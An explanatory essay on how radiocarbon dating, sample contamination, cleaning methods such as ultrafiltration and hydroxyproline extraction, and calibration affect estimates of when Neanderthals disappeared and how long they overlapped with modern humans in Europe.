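# Dating the Neanderthal disappearance and the length of overlap with modern humans

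## Neanderthals, modern humans and how radiocarbon gives an age

Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) evolved in Africa and reached Europe during the last ten or fifteen thousand years of the Neanderthals' existence. Researchers need accurate dates to establish how long the two populations shared the continent and whether they lived in any part of it at the same time. Most of the dates come from radiocarbon dating, which estimates age from the decay of a rare form of carbon. Because 40,000 years is close to the greatest age the method can measure, tiny laboratory errors can shift a date by thousands of years. In the 1990s, many archaeologists believed that the last Neanderthals had lived some ten thousand years later than researchers now think.

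Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, describe a fossil record of hundreds of individuals, from Portugal to the Altai mountains of central Asia and from the bed of the North Sea to caves in Israel. The Neanderthal and modern lineages last shared an ancestor 600,000 to 800,000 years ago, according to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*, and when they met again they could still have children together. About 1.5 to 2.1 per cent of the DNA of people of non-African descent comes from Neanderthals. "Disappearance" therefore means the end of a population with a distinctive skeleton and its own ways of making things, although some of its genes survive in people today.

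### What "overlap" can mean

Some of the disagreement about the length of the overlap comes from using one word for different things.

Continental overlap is the time during which both populations lived somewhere in Europe. The University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans 'overlapped' in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014), which announced the results of a six-year dating project, put it at 2,600 to 5,400 years. This range does not show that the two populations lived near each other. The overlap would be just as long if the last Neanderthals had all lived in Spain and the first modern humans had all lived in Bulgaria, more than a thousand kilometres away.

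Regional overlap is the time during which Neanderthals and modern humans lived in the same region, whether or not they met. It can be zero in one region even when continental overlap lasted millennia. Higham, Frouin and colleagues dated four sites in southern Italy and concluded that Neanderthals had probably disappeared from there before modern humans arrived (*Chronometric data and stratigraphic evidence support discontinuity between Neanderthals and early Homo*, 2024). Tom Higham, who also led the Oxford project, told Live Science that modern humans seem to have entered uninhabited land in some parts of Europe, while in others the two populations probably overlapped.

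Contact means that Neanderthals and modern humans actually met. Dates alone cannot establish this, because two camps in one valley can have dates that agree within their errors and still be centuries apart. Establishing contact requires evidence of interbreeding or of an exchange of objects or techniques. DNA shows that the two groups met, but they could have done so in western Asia as well as in Europe, and the University of Oxford announcement did not settle where or how often. It also reported no evidence that they had lived closely together, and archaeologists still know of no site that shows this.

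### Why tools stand in for people

Most caves that Neanderthals used contain no human bones, but they do contain stone tools, charcoal and the bones of butchered animals. Vergano (2014) reported in *Neanderthals Died Out 10,000 Years Earlier Than Thought* that the samples in the Oxford project came largely from prey such as deer, bison and mammoth, with cut marks from stone blades. Dating such a bone shows when the animal died. To work out who killed it, archaeologists identify which industry, or recurring style of stone toolmaking, the tools in the same layer belong to. Five industries matter most here.

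| Industry | Where | What it looks like | Usual makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mousterian | Iberia to southern Siberia | Flakes and side-scrapers from carefully prepared cores, mostly of local stone | Neanderthals (in Europe) |
| Châtelperronian | France and northern Spain | Blades and points with one blunted edge | Neanderthals, though not all researchers agree |
| Uluzzian | Italy and Greece | Small flakes and bladelets split on an anvil, crescent-shaped pieces, bone awls, shell beads | Mostly modern humans, since 2011 |
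| Protoaurignacian | France, northern Spain, Italy | Bladelets, often with lightly trimmed edges, and shell ornaments | Modern humans |
| Early Aurignacian | Much of Europe | Shorter bladelets from thick, keel-shaped cores, and antler points | Modern humans |

Archaeologists long called the Châtelperronian and the Uluzzian "transitional" because both fall between the Mousterian below and the Aurignacian above. In Italy the Uluzzian always lies above the Mousterian, and the Protoaurignacian, where present, lies above the Uluzzian. So if the Mousterian is a reliable sign of Neanderthals, the top Mousterian layer in a cave holds the last traces Neanderthals left there, and dating that layer dates their departure.

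The link between an industry and its makers is the weak point, because it rests on the few sites where tools and human remains turn up together, and the remains are sometimes very slight. In 1964, excavators found two milk teeth in the Uluzzian layers of Grotta del Cavallo, in the heel of Italy. These were long the only human remains known from the industry, and Higham and colleagues write in the supplement to their Italian study that only one other site may have yielded any. Researchers attributed the Uluzzian to Neanderthals until 2011, when a new analysis identified the teeth as those of modern humans. Douka, Higham and colleagues (2014), in *On the chronology of the Uluzzian*, describe how much significance the industry gained from that reassignment. The attribution of the Protoaurignacian also depends on two milk teeth, one from Riparo Bombrini and one from Fumane, which *From Neandertals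 to modern humans* cites as support for modern human makers. Re-identifying a single tooth can therefore reassign a whole industry and all its dates from one population to the other, and some of these attributions remain in dispute.

### From carbon-14 to an age

Carbon has two stable forms, carbon-12 and carbon-13, and a radioactive one, carbon-14. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14 high in the atmosphere by changing nitrogen nuclei: a neutron takes the place of a proton. The new atoms combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, plants take this up, and animals get it by eating plants. While an organism lives, food keeps replacing the carbon-14 that decays. After death nothing replaces it, and the amount falls by half in every half-life, which Kutschera (2019), in *The Half-Life of 14C*, gives as 5,700 ± 30 years. (This is a lucky accident of nuclear structure. A decay of this type would normally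 have a half-life of a few days, and archaeologists would have no use for it.)

Decay of this kind follows an exponential law. If F is the carbon-14 left in a sample as a fraction of the modern level, then F = e^(−t/τ), where t is the age and τ is the average lifetime of a carbon-14 atom, equal to the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Solving for the age gives the formula that Stuiver and Polach (1977), in *Reporting of 14C Data*, set down as the convention for the field:

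age = −8033 × ln(F)

The result is a radiocarbon age, in radiocarbon years before 1950 (14C BP). F is the ratio of the sample's carbon-14 level to a modern level, which scientists define using a standard batch of oxalic acid referenced to wood that grew in 1890. Living things take up some forms of carbon more readily than others, so the laboratory also measures carbon-13 and adjusts every sample to the value typical of wood. For collagen, the protein that laboratories extract from bone, this shifts the age by about 80 years. The year of measurement does not affect the age, because the sample and the standard lose carbon-14 at the same rate and their ratio stays fixed.

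The number 8,033 is the average lifetime, in years, implied by a half-life of 5,568 years. Willard Libby, who developed the method in Chicago in the late 1940s, used that half-life for the first dates. A half-life of 5,700 years would give an average lifetime of 8,223 years. By 1957 physicists had better values for the half-life, about three per cent longer than Libby's, and *Zero BP Plus 34*, a history of the journal *Radiocarbon*, says these threatened "utter chaos" in the literature. An editor named Flint predicted that authors would correct dates that others had already corrected, adding three per cent to a sample's published age with each citation. A conference at Cambridge in 1962 decided to keep Libby's value, and another in California reaffirmed the decision in 1976, as the journal's *Notice to Readers* records.

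The wrong half-life alone therefore makes radiocarbon ages about 2.4 per cent too low, but this error doesn't affect the calendar dates. To get calendar years, researchers compare a sample's radiocarbon age with the radiocarbon ages of samples whose true age they know, and they calculate both with the same half-life. The Oxford Radiocarbon Accelerator Unit's *Radiocarbon Dating* calls the issue "redundant" for that reason.

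The formula also assumes that the atmosphere always held the same proportion of carbon-14, which is false and causes a much larger error. The Campanian Ignimbrite, a huge eruption near Naples, shows the size of this error. *High-precision 14C and 40Ar/39Ar dating of the Campanian Ignimbrite (Y-5)* reports an average age of 34,290 ± 90 radiocarbon years for charred wood in the deposits, while argon dating, which does not use carbon, puts the eruption at about 39,850 years ago. The half-life accounts for some 800 years of the 5,560-year difference. Nearly all the rest arises because the atmosphere was richer in carbon-14 than it is today, so organisms of the time started with more of it and now look too young.

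### A piece of charcoal from Castelcivita

Grotta di Castelcivita is a cave south-east of Naples with about 2.6 metres of archaeological deposit. From bottom to top, the layers are Mousterian, Uluzzian, Protoaurignacian and Early Aurignacian. The flowstone that seals the top contains ash from the Campanian Ignimbrite. Higham and colleagues list a piece of charcoal, probably holly, from the uppermost Uluzzian layer. Its F was 0.01114 ± 0.0005, which is about one-ninetieth of the carbon-14 level in modern wood.

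The natural logarithm of 0.01114 is −4.497. Multiplying this by −8,033 gives 36,126, and the published age, calculated before F was rounded, is 36,120. An error of 0.0005 is 4.5 per cent of 0.01114, and 4.5 per cent of 8,033 is 360 years, so the full result is 36,120 ± 360 radiocarbon years. The ± figure is one standard deviation, so there is roughly one chance in three that the true value lies outside that range. Oxilia, Bortolini and Marciani, in *Direct evidence that late Neanderthal occupation precedes a technological shift*, give a calendar age of 41,910 to 40,570 years ago for this layer.

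CARD (2017), an online database of radiocarbon dates, links the same piece of charcoal to a second sample number, and its list for the cave gives the second result as 33,350 ± 310. This is almost certainly wrong, because it makes the charcoal younger than the ash above it. The most likely cause is a trace of later carbon. Modern carbon making up less than half of one per cent of the sample would explain the whole difference.

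### Why the method stops near 50,000 years

Radiocarbon dating has an upper age limit because old samples have too little carbon-14 left to measure reliably, although the formula itself has no such limit. The table shows how much carbon-14 remains at different radiocarbon ages, and the range of ages that results if F is uncertain by 0.0005, as it was for the Castelcivita charcoal.

| Radiocarbon age | Carbon-14 left (% of modern level) | Range of ages for F ± 0.0005 |
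| --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 | 2.39 | 29,830 to 30,170 |
| 40,000 | 0.69 | 39,440 to 40,610 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 48,190 to 52,340 |
| 55,000 | 0.11 | 51,900 to 60,110 |

The same error in F that makes an age uncertain by less than two centuries either way at 30,000 years makes it uncertain by about two millennia at 50,000. The ranges also extend further on the older side, because the logarithm steepens as F approaches zero. Many samples have larger errors. Two bones from the same layer at Castelcivita had errors in F about twice as large as the charcoal's, and gave ages of 38,300 ± 1,000 years.

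In a sufficiently old sample, the remaining carbon-14 can't be distinguished from the background, the small amount that a laboratory detects even in material that should have none. The Oxford Radiocarbon Accelerator Unit measures its background by dating bones far older than the method can reach. When F is less than twice its standard deviation, Stuiver and Polach recommend giving only a minimum age, which the laboratory calculates from F plus two standard deviations. For example, an F of 0.0008 ± 0.0005 gives a best estimate of about 57,000 years, but the laboratory should report the age as "older than 50,800". *A 41,500 year-old decorated ivory pendant from Stajnia Cave (Poland)* reports the age of a piece of mammoth tusk from the cave this way, as "> 50,000".

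Estimates of radiocarbon's limit differ a little. The Oxford laboratory puts it at 50,000 to 55,000 years. *Bone need not remain an elephant in the room for radiocarbon dating* gives a technical limit of 55,000 to 57,000 years for modern accelerators, but a practical limit of about 48,000 for bone because contamination is difficult to remove. The last Neanderthals are recent enough to date under any of these limits, though not by a wide margin.

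### The older picture of late survival

Through the 1990s and much of the 2000s, the usual account was that Neanderthals dwindled to their last refuges about 30,000 years ago, or even later. Southern Iberia was the favoured location for these refuges, and Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar was its best-known site. Modern humans had reached Europe by 40,000 years ago at the latest, so this account implied that the two groups coexisted for ten thousand years or more, long enough to fit almost any explanation involving trade, imitation or slow competition.

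The dates behind this account were often unreliable. Rachel Wood, a radiocarbon specialist on the Oxford project, told Vergano that ten years earlier the dates within a site had often been "completely mixed", instead of getting steadily younger from the bottom layers to the top. At Castelcivita, for example, eight of the ten dates that CARD lists from other laboratories are younger than the ash that seals the cave. Higham (2011), in *European Middle and Upper Palaeolithic radiocarbon dates are often older than they look*, argued that as many as 70 per cent of the oldest published dates might be too young, largely because of contamination.

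Researchers gradually gave up the later dates for the last Neanderthals. In April 2014 Villa and Roebroeks still cited dates of about 37,000 years ago for Neanderthals in southern Iberia and about 38,000 for remains from Vindija in Croatia. Four months later the Oxford project dated the Neanderthal disappearance to about 40,000 years ago and could not confirm the late Iberian dates. Erik Trinkaus, a palaeontologist whose own work had supported a last refuge in Spain, objected that some of the samples had not come from Neanderthal layers. He also told Vergano that a "long, slow and complex" disappearance was not a new idea.

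## Removing later carbon from very old bone and charcoal

The late dates for the last Neanderthals were too young mainly because laboratories had not removed all the later carbon that had contaminated the samples. When laboratories applied newer, harsher treatments to the bones of some of the best-known late Neanderthals, the dates came out thousands of years older. The treatments differ in what they remove, how much of the sample they use up and how precise a date they give, and specialists still disagree about which to trust.

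### What one per cent of modern carbon does

Suppose that a fraction c of the carbon in a sample is modern and the rest is original. The carbon-14 level that the laboratory measures is then a weighted average:

measured F = (1 − c) × true F + c

A bone with a true age of 50,000 radiocarbon years has an F of 0.00198. If 1 per cent of its carbon is modern, the measured F is 0.99 × 0.00198 + 0.01, or 0.01196, and the age formula gives 35,600 years. More than four-fifths of the carbon-14 in that sample comes from the contaminant.

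| True radiocarbon age | Measured age with 0.1% modern carbon | Measured age with 1% modern carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 4,990 | 4,930 |
| 30,000 | 29,700 | 27,200 |
| 40,000 | 38,900 | 32,800 |
| 50,000 | 46,700 | 35,600 |

An archaeologist would probably never notice if later carbon made a 5,000-year-old farming village look 70 years too young. The same level of contamination makes a 40,000-year-old bone look more than 7,000 years too young, which is enough to make an ordinary Neanderthal look like a late survivor.

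A laboratory that always left one per cent of modern carbon in its samples would never get a date older than 37,000 years, because even a sample with no carbon-14 of its own would have an F of 0.01. Bones that were really 10,000 years apart would seem less than 3,000 years apart.

Old carbon does much less harm. If 1 per cent of the carbon in a sample comes from something like petroleum, which has no carbon-14 left, the sample looks about 80 years too old, whatever its true age. Serious contamination errors in this period therefore nearly all run in one direction, and when several dates for one bone disagree, the oldest is usually nearest the truth. (The contaminant need not be modern, of course. Carbon that is itself 10,000 radiocarbon years old has 29 per cent of the modern level, so it takes about three and a half times as much of it to do the same damage.)

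### Where the later carbon comes from

Buried bone and charcoal take up carbon from the ground. Much of it is in humic acids, the brown, soluble remains of decayed plants, which water carries down from younger layers. Some of these acids bond chemically to the bone's collagen, and ordinary washing does not remove them.

Museums are the other main source of later carbon. Nineteenth-century excavators often strengthened fragile bones with glue, wax or varnish, and seldom recorded it. Devièse, Abrams and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating the timing of Neanderthal disappearance in Northwest Europe*, became suspicious of a Neanderthal thigh bone from Fonds-de-Forêt in Belgium because its surface was shiny. They heated a little bone powder to 600 °C, analysed the vapour and found paraffin and an acrylic resin, traces of two undocumented treatments. A human upper jaw from Kent's Cavern in Devon,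 which Oxford dated in 1988 to 30,900 ± 900 radiocarbon years, had a thin coat of water-soluble glue. Higham, Jacobi and Bronk Ramsey (2006), in *AMS Radiocarbon Dating of Ancient Bone Using Ultrafiltration*, dated animal bones from just above and below where the jaw was found, and concluded that it was more likely to be between 35,000 and 37,000 radiocarbon years old.

Laboratories also add carbon to samples through reagents, equipment and handling. Oxford purified some of its samples on resin columns until 2000, but stopped partly because resin might leak into the sample.

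### Cleaning charcoal

Charcoal is mostly carbon and contains no distinctive molecule to extract, so the laboratory has to remove everything else. In the usual treatment, hydrochloric acid dissolves carbonates left by groundwater, sodium hydroxide dissolves humic acids, and a second acid bath removes any carbon dioxide that the alkali has absorbed from the air. This is enough for most periods. In very old charcoal, however, some humic material can survive, and a few tenths of a per cent is enough to affect the result, as the second date for the Castelcivita charcoal suggests.

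In the 1990s Michael Bird and colleagues developed a harsher procedure, acid-base oxidation with stepped combustion. It replaces the last acid bath with many hours in a hot mixture of sulphuric acid and potassium dichromate, which oxidises all but the most resistant carbon. The laboratory then burns the surviving charcoal in stages. It first heats the charcoal to about 630 °C and discards the gas, along with any remaining contaminants that burn easily, then raises the temperature further and collects the carbon dioxide for dating.

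This procedure can use up most of a sample, and poorly preserved charcoal may dissolve completely, so it works best on large, hard pieces. Even when all the contamination is removed, the date is the age of the wood, which may already have been old when someone burned it. Charcoal also lacks the cut marks that can connect a bone with people.

### Collagen and the ultrafilter

Bone can carry cut marks that show human activity, and researchers can identify a Neanderthal bone without relying on stone tools. But later carbon is harder to remove from bone than from charcoal. Higham and colleagues noted in their 2006 study of ultrafiltration that other researchers had found bone often gave younger ages than charcoal from the same Palaeolithic layer.

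The basic treatment follows a method that Longin published in 1971. Higham, Bronk Ramsey and colleagues describe Oxford's version in *Revised direct radiocarbon dating of the Vindija G1 Upper Paleolithic Neandertals*. The laboratory blasts the surface clean and drills out 0.5 to 1 gram of bone powder. It dissolves the bone's mineral with acid and the humic acids with a base, followed by more acid. This leaves crude collagen, whose molecules consist of three long chains twisted together. Heating the collagen in weakly acidic water at 75 °C for 20 hours untwists the chains and turns it into dissolved gelatin. An 8-micrometre filter then catches sediment and other undissolved material. In most bones this removes much of the contamination, but in difficult cases up to 8 to 10 per cent can remain.

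Ultrafiltration, which Oxford adopted in 2000, adds one more step. The laboratory spins the gelatin in a centrifuge against a membrane that holds back molecules above 30,000 atomic mass units. An intact collagen chain has a mass of roughly 100,000 units, so it stays behind. Salts, broken bits of collagen and small molecules from the soil pass through, and the laboratory discards them. It then freeze-dries and dates the large molecules that remain.

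The filters were themselves a source of contamination, because their membranes came coated with glycerol that the manufacturer's recommended cleaning did not fully remove. The carbon in the glycerol was more than 35,000 years old, so it made small samples of recent bone look 100 to 300 years too old. It could have had little effect on Neanderthal dates, because the carbon in Neanderthal bone is of similar age, but Oxford still had to devise a better way to clean the filters.

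Oxford measures its background with two bison bones from Alaska, both more than 60,000 years old, which go through the same chemistry as the samples. Any carbon-14 in them beyond what the later stages add must have come from the chemical treatment, and the laboratory subtracts it from its results. After correction, the larger bison samples averaged −0.020 ± 0.16 per cent of the modern level, which is consistent with zero, but the uncertainty is nearly as large as the 0.20 per cent that survives in a bone of 50,000 radiocarbon years. The correction covers only carbon that the laboratory adds, and can't allow for soil acids or glue in a particular bone, because the bison bones do not contain them.

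The best evidence that ultrafiltration works comes from animal remains that should be too old for radiocarbon dating. Higham and colleagues redated bones from British sites where the bison and reindeer are typical of a cold period well over 50,000 years ago. A bison from Windy Knoll in Derbyshire was first dated to 37,300 ± 1,100, but the new result was older than 51,700. A hyaena tooth from Robin Hood Cave, also in Derbyshire, went from 22,880 ± 240 to older than 52,800. If the contaminant was modern, it had supplied between 5 and 6 per cent of the carbon in the first sample from the tooth.

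Ultrafiltration does not make every date older. A well-preserved human thigh bone from Kostenki in Russia gave a date of 32,600 ± 1,100 before ultrafiltration and 32,070 ± 190 after it, the same age within the errors.

Ultrafiltration does not remove humic acids that are still bonded to collagen chains, because they are part of a large molecule that the membrane retains.

### Two checks that a bad sample can pass

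One of the two main measurements laboratories use to decide whether collagen is fit to date is the yield, which is the weight of collagen extracted as a percentage of the weight of the bone. Fresh bone is more than a fifth collagen. Oxford normally refuses bone that yields less than 1 per cent, because a fixed amount of contamination affects the date more when there is less collagen to dilute it. The same requirement can be used to screen old results. Several British hyaena teeth with published dates yielded little or no collagen when Oxford tried again, and Higham and colleagues recommended setting those dates aside.

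The other measurement is the ratio of carbon to nitrogen atoms, which is just under 3.2 in modern bone. Humic acids and most glues contain more carbon per nitrogen atom than collagen does, so they raise the ratio. Oxford accepts values from 2.9 to 3.5.

This range identifies heavily contaminated samples but is almost no help in detecting smaller amounts of contamination that still matter. A contaminant that contains no nitrogen has to supply nearly 9 per cent of the carbon to raise the ratio from 3.2 to 3.5. At 1 per cent, which is enough to make a 50,000-year-old bone look 14,000 years too young, the ratio rises only to 3.23. Glue made from animal bones does not raise the ratio, because the glue is collagen.

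Repeating the measurement at another laboratory doesn't help much either. *Retreat and extinction of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* reports a surprisingly young toe bone from Stajnia Cave in Poland, with only 0.3 per cent collagen and a carbon-to-nitrogen ratio of 3.6. One laboratory dated it to 20,930 ± 140 and another to 21,900 ± 90, and the researchers took the similarity as a sign of reliability. But two laboratories that clean the same powder in similar ways may well leave the same contaminant in it, so their agreement is better evidence that they measured the carbon accurately than that they removed the contamination.

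### Vindija and the limits of ultrafiltration

In 1998 and 1999 Oxford dated two Neanderthal bones from layer G1 of Vindija, a cave in northern Croatia. A piece of lower jaw, Vi-207, gave an age of 29,080 ± 400 radiocarbon years, and a piece of skull, Vi-208, gave 28,020 ± 360. They were then the most recent Neanderthals known. The layer also contained bone points of a kind associated with the Aurignacian, so it seemed that Neanderthals had lived late enough to make or acquire modern human tools.

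By 2006 only 129 milligrams of powder remained from the jaw and 230 from the skull. Higham and colleagues first repeated the old treatment and got about 29,000 radiocarbon years for both bones. After they ultrafiltered the gelatin, the skull's date rose to 32,400 ± 800, with an acceptable carbon-to-nitrogen ratio of 3.4. The jaw also gave 32,400, but with an error of 1,800 years and a ratio of 4.3, which suggested that the filter had kept a contaminant with large molecules. The team did not claim that this date was accurate. It concluded that the Neanderthals of layer G1 had lived around 32,000 radiocarbon years ago or somewhat earlier.

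There were already reasons to suspect a greater age. *No Evidence of Neandertal mtDNA Contribution to Early Modern Humans* gives dates of 38,310 ± 2,130 and more than 42,000 for other Neanderthal remains from the cave, although these may come from the same individual.

Devièse, Karavanić and colleagues (2017), in *Direct dating of Neanderthal remains from the site of Vindija Cave*, redated the jaw and the skull from a single amino acid and found both to be older than 40,000 radiocarbon years. If the skull is 40,000 radiocarbon years old and its contaminant was modern, the contamination formula gives about 2.4 per cent modern carbon in the original sample and about 1.1 per cent in the ultrafiltered one. Ultrafiltration had therefore removed more than half of the contamination but corrected little more than a third of the error in the date. The first date for the skull was the least accurate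 of all, even though its sample had a carbon-to-nitrogen ratio of 3.2, the kind of value laboratories hope to see.

The new dates also weakened the connection between the Neanderthals and the bone points. Devièse and colleagues tried to date six of the points. Five contained no collagen, and one gave a date of 29,500 ± 400, more than ten thousand years younger than the Neanderthals. This date and those for animal bones from the same layers suggest that material of different ages became mixed in the ground, though the team wanted more work before drawing a firm conclusion.

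### Dating a single amino acid

The amino acid hydroxyproline is useful for dating bone because it occurs almost nowhere except in collagen. The laboratory extracts collagen in the usual way and breaks its chains down into separate amino acids, which also frees the humic acids that had bonded to the chains. It then pumps the mixture through a column in which different amino acids travel at different speeds (liquid chromatography), collects the hydroxyproline as it emerges and dates only that. A contaminant remains in the dated sample only if it leaves the column with the hydroxyproline or contains hydroxyproline itself.

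Dating hydroxyproline alone requires more collagen than dating ultrafiltered gelatin. Hydroxyproline accounts for 13 per cent of the carbon in mammalian collagen, according to the University of Oxford. An ordinary Oxford sample contains 1.7 milligrams of carbon, which four or five milligrams of gelatin can supply. Getting that much carbon from hydroxyproline would take about 30 milligrams of gelatin, even if none were lost in processing. Neanderthal bones rarely yield that much, so laboratories measure smaller samples and accept larger errors.

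An early trial involved modern human burials at Sungir in Russia. Archaeologists believed that the graves were close in age, yet the published dates ran from 19,160 ± 270 to 28,800 ± 240. Nalawade-Chavan, McCullagh and Hedges (2014), in *New Hydroxyproline Radiocarbon Dates from Sungir, Russia, Confirm Early Mid Upper Palaeolithic*, report hydroxyproline dates of about 30,000 for two of the skeletons and for a mammoth bone from the same site. The agreement between the three bones is good evidence that the treatment removed contamination that had varied between them.

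When the Vindija results appeared, the archaeologist João Zilhão, who was not involved in the work, accepted that isolating an amino acid could avoid contamination. He wanted other laboratories to reproduce the results before anyone relied on them, according to collection.news' *新技術*, a Chinese-language report.

### Mezmaiskaya

Mezmaiskaya Cave, in the northern Caucasus, once seemed to have had another late Neanderthal population. The infant in *Molecular analysis of Neanderthal DNA from the northern Caucasus*, an early DNA study, had a radiocarbon age of about 29,000 years, and the paper assumed that modern humans had finished replacing Neanderthals about 28,000 years ago. In 2011 a team from Cork, Oxford and St Petersburg dated a Neanderthal infant from the cave's late Middle Palaeolithic layer to 39,700 radiocarbon years, according to University College Cork's *Neanderthals died out earlier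 than previously thought*.

These ages come from two different infants, unlike those at Vindija, where the same bone was re-dated. The infant with the younger date came from a deeper layer than the one with the older date, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. The 2011 team also dated animal bones from its infant's layer, which makes an isolated error less likely. Ron Pinhasi of University College Cork and colleagues later extended the work to Georgia, south of the mountains, and found no sign of Neanderthals there or at Mezmaiskaya after 39,000 calendar years ago.

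Ultrafiltration had by then started to undermine the late dates from southern Iberia too.

### Spy, Engis and Fonds-de-Forêt

Belgium was the last part of north-western Europe with a strong case for late Neanderthals. Excavators at Spy Cave found two Neanderthal skeletons in 1885 and 1886, and researchers later identified more Neanderthal remains among the animal bones. Twelve radiocarbon dates for these remains ranged from about 42,000 to 28,000 calendar years ago. In 2021, Devièse and colleagues used hydroxyproline to redate four of the Spy bones, a child's remains from Engis and the thigh bone from Fonds-de-Forêt.

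| Specimen | Earlier radiocarbon ages | Hydroxyproline age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spy, vertebra | 36,250 ± 500 | 41,600 ± 2,400 |
| Spy, child's milk tooth | 33,950 ± 550; 33,450 ± 600 | 41,700 ± 2,300 |
| Spy, molar | 34,650 ± 600 | 41,500 ± 1,800 |
| Spy, upper jaw holding that molar | 35,810 (+260/−240) | 37,700 ± 2,200 |
| Spy, shoulder blade | 23,880 ± 240; 24,730 ± 240; 31,810 ± 250 | 33,700 ± 550 (rejected) |
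| Engis, child | 26,820 ± 340; 27,670 ± 140; 30,460 ± 210 (skull) | 39,900 ± 1,700 (tooth) |
| Fonds-de-Forêt, thigh bone | none given | 38,800 ± 900; 39,500 ± 1,100 |

Contamination with only about 0.8 per cent modern carbon would explain the molar's previous date. The drawback of the method is that its dates can be imprecise. The hydroxyproline date for the jaw that held the molar has so large an error that it agrees both with the molar's new date, which is 3,800 years older, and with the previous date that the team was trying to replace.

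The treatment failed on the shoulder blade. Its new date was older than the previous three but still implausibly young, so the team tested the bone for DNA and found none from Neanderthals. Between 9.7 and 12.8 per cent of the mitochondrial fragments came from the cattle family and the rest from modern people, and few showed the chemical damage typical of ancient DNA. Someone had evidently soaked the bone in glue made from cattle, which contains hydroxyproline that no laboratory can separate from the Neanderthal's. The Engis skull may also have been soaked in glue, since it fell to pieces when its finder lifted it out in the winter of 1829–30 and its surface is now shiny. The team avoided it and drilled one of the child's teeth instead. The thigh bone passed the DNA test, with plenty of Neanderthal DNA and none from animals.

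Devièse and colleagues describe the old Spy dates as up to 10,000 years too young. The University of Oxford's *Neanderthals disappeared from North West Europe earlier than thought* (2021) puts the error at up to 5,000 years. The 10,000-year figure fits only the shoulder blade, whose new date is also wrong. The new dates for the vertebra and the two teeth are between 5,000 and a little over 8,000 years older than the old ones.

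The team used the acceptable dates to estimate that Neanderthals disappeared from the region between 44,200 and 40,600 calendar years ago, at 95.4 per cent probability. The previous estimate, for Spy alone, was 41,210 to 37,830. Under the new estimate, Neanderthals no longer appear to have lived in Belgium during an otherwise empty interval before modern humans arrived. However, the estimate rests on only seven dates from three caves. The team left out six other Belgian caves with Neanderthal remains because the remains were too old, undated or dated by other methods.

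### Is a wide but clean date worth having?

Talamo, Kromer and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the future*, object that hydroxyproline dates are too imprecise for the questions they are used to answer. Their example is one of the two dates for the Fonds-de-Forêt thigh bone, 39,500 ± 1,100, which on their calibration covers 1,730 calendar years at 68 per cent probability. That range includes the end of a cold period and the start of a warm one. It also overlaps the narrower ranges, of 680 and 1,060 years, for two modern humans from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria. The date therefore cannot show whether this Neanderthal was alive at the same time as either of them, or what the climate was like. Talamo and colleagues regard any date on human bone from this period with an error above 500 years as too inaccurate to establish when the two populations interacted.

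They also dispute that hydroxyproline is needed for accuracy. At Vindija, ultrafiltered collagen from two Neanderthal bones gave dates of 44,450 ± 550 and 44,500 ± 600, while hydroxyproline from a third gave 44,300 ± 1,200. The dates agree, and the ultrafiltered ones have about half the error. They accept that hydroxyproline is useful for getting an approximate date when a sample is heavily contaminated with glue.

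Users of hydroxyproline worry instead about undetected contamination, which a date's ± figure does not cover because it reflects only measurement error. In 2021, Devièse and colleagues warned that contamination may have left other published dates from this period too young, and argued that models of the Neanderthal disappearance should use only dates from robust treatments.

The evidence from these bones suggests that hydroxyproline dating is more accurate than ultrafiltration. The Vindija comparison involves three different bones and shows that ultrafiltration works when the collagen is good, but ultrafiltration left the date of the skull fragment Vi-208 more than 7,000 years too young. A 500-year limit alone would accept the original Vindija dates (± 360 and ± 400) and the shoulder blade at 23,880 ± 240, and would reject every hydroxyproline date that corrected them. Talamo and colleagues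 also require well-preserved collagen and careful cleaning, but the usual collagen checks are too coarse to detect 1 per cent of modern carbon.

Their concession about glue also seems to put the boundary in the wrong place. Hydroxyproline is useless against glue made from bone, as the shoulder blade showed. And it helps with bones that have never been near a glue pot: the Spy vertebra had no conservation treatment and its first date came from ultrafiltered collagen, yet that date was apparently some 5,000 years too young. (The word "apparently" is needed because the new error is so wide that the two dates differ by only a little more than two standard deviations.)

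Talamo and colleagues are right about precision. At two standard deviations either way, the vertebra's date covers 9,600 radiocarbon years. It can show that this individual was probably not a late survivor, but it cannot place the individual before or after anyone else. Repeating the measurement would improve precision where there is enough bone. The two dates for the Fonds-de-Forêt thigh bone, for example, average about 39,100 ± 700. But if a sample is contaminated, repeated measurements will narrow the error range without correcting the date.

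Ultrafiltration suits recently excavated, untreated bone with plenty of collagen, where it can give dates precise enough to establish the sequence of events within a site. Hydroxyproline dating suits museum specimens treated with wax, varnish or synthetic resin, bones with stubborn soil contamination, and any bone whose earlier dates disagree. A specimen that may contain animal glue needs a DNA test first, and a tooth may be safer to date than a glued skull. Devièse and colleagues recommend hydroxyproline dating with DNA analysis for all Palaeolithic human remains. This would be the safest course, but not every museum is willing to lose the bone it requires.

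Most of the record has not had that treatment. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) studied Belgian and French Neanderthals dated to between about 52,500 and 36,150 years ago, and warned that modern carbon may have biased some of the youngest dates. The same doubt applies to early modern humans. Devièse and colleagues note that the important dates for modern human remains from Peştera cu Oase in Romania did not come from hydroxyproline and may be minimum ages. If laboratories cleaned only the Neanderthal samples more thoroughly, the dates for the last Neanderthals would become older while those for the first modern humans stayed the same, and the apparent overlap would shrink only because the samples were treated differently.

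## Converting radiocarbon years into calendar years

Even a well-cleaned sample gives an age in radiocarbon years, which vary in length when measured in calendar years. Between about 48,000 and 40,000 years ago they were unusually short, with up to two radiocarbon years for every calendar year. The last Neanderthals and the first modern humans to settle in Europe lived during this period, so counting their overlap in radiocarbon years greatly overstates its length.

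### Why the two scales differ

The age formula treats every organism as if it had started with the modern level of carbon-14. Researchers recognised in the late 1950s that the atmospheric level had changed over time (Reimer 2021, *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration*), and they first corrected for this using tree rings of known age. The level depends on how fast cosmic rays produce carbon-14 and how fast the oceans absorb it. Scientists express the level as Δ14C, the difference from the modern standard in parts per thousand (‰). Air with a Δ14C of 700‰ has 1.7 times the modern level.

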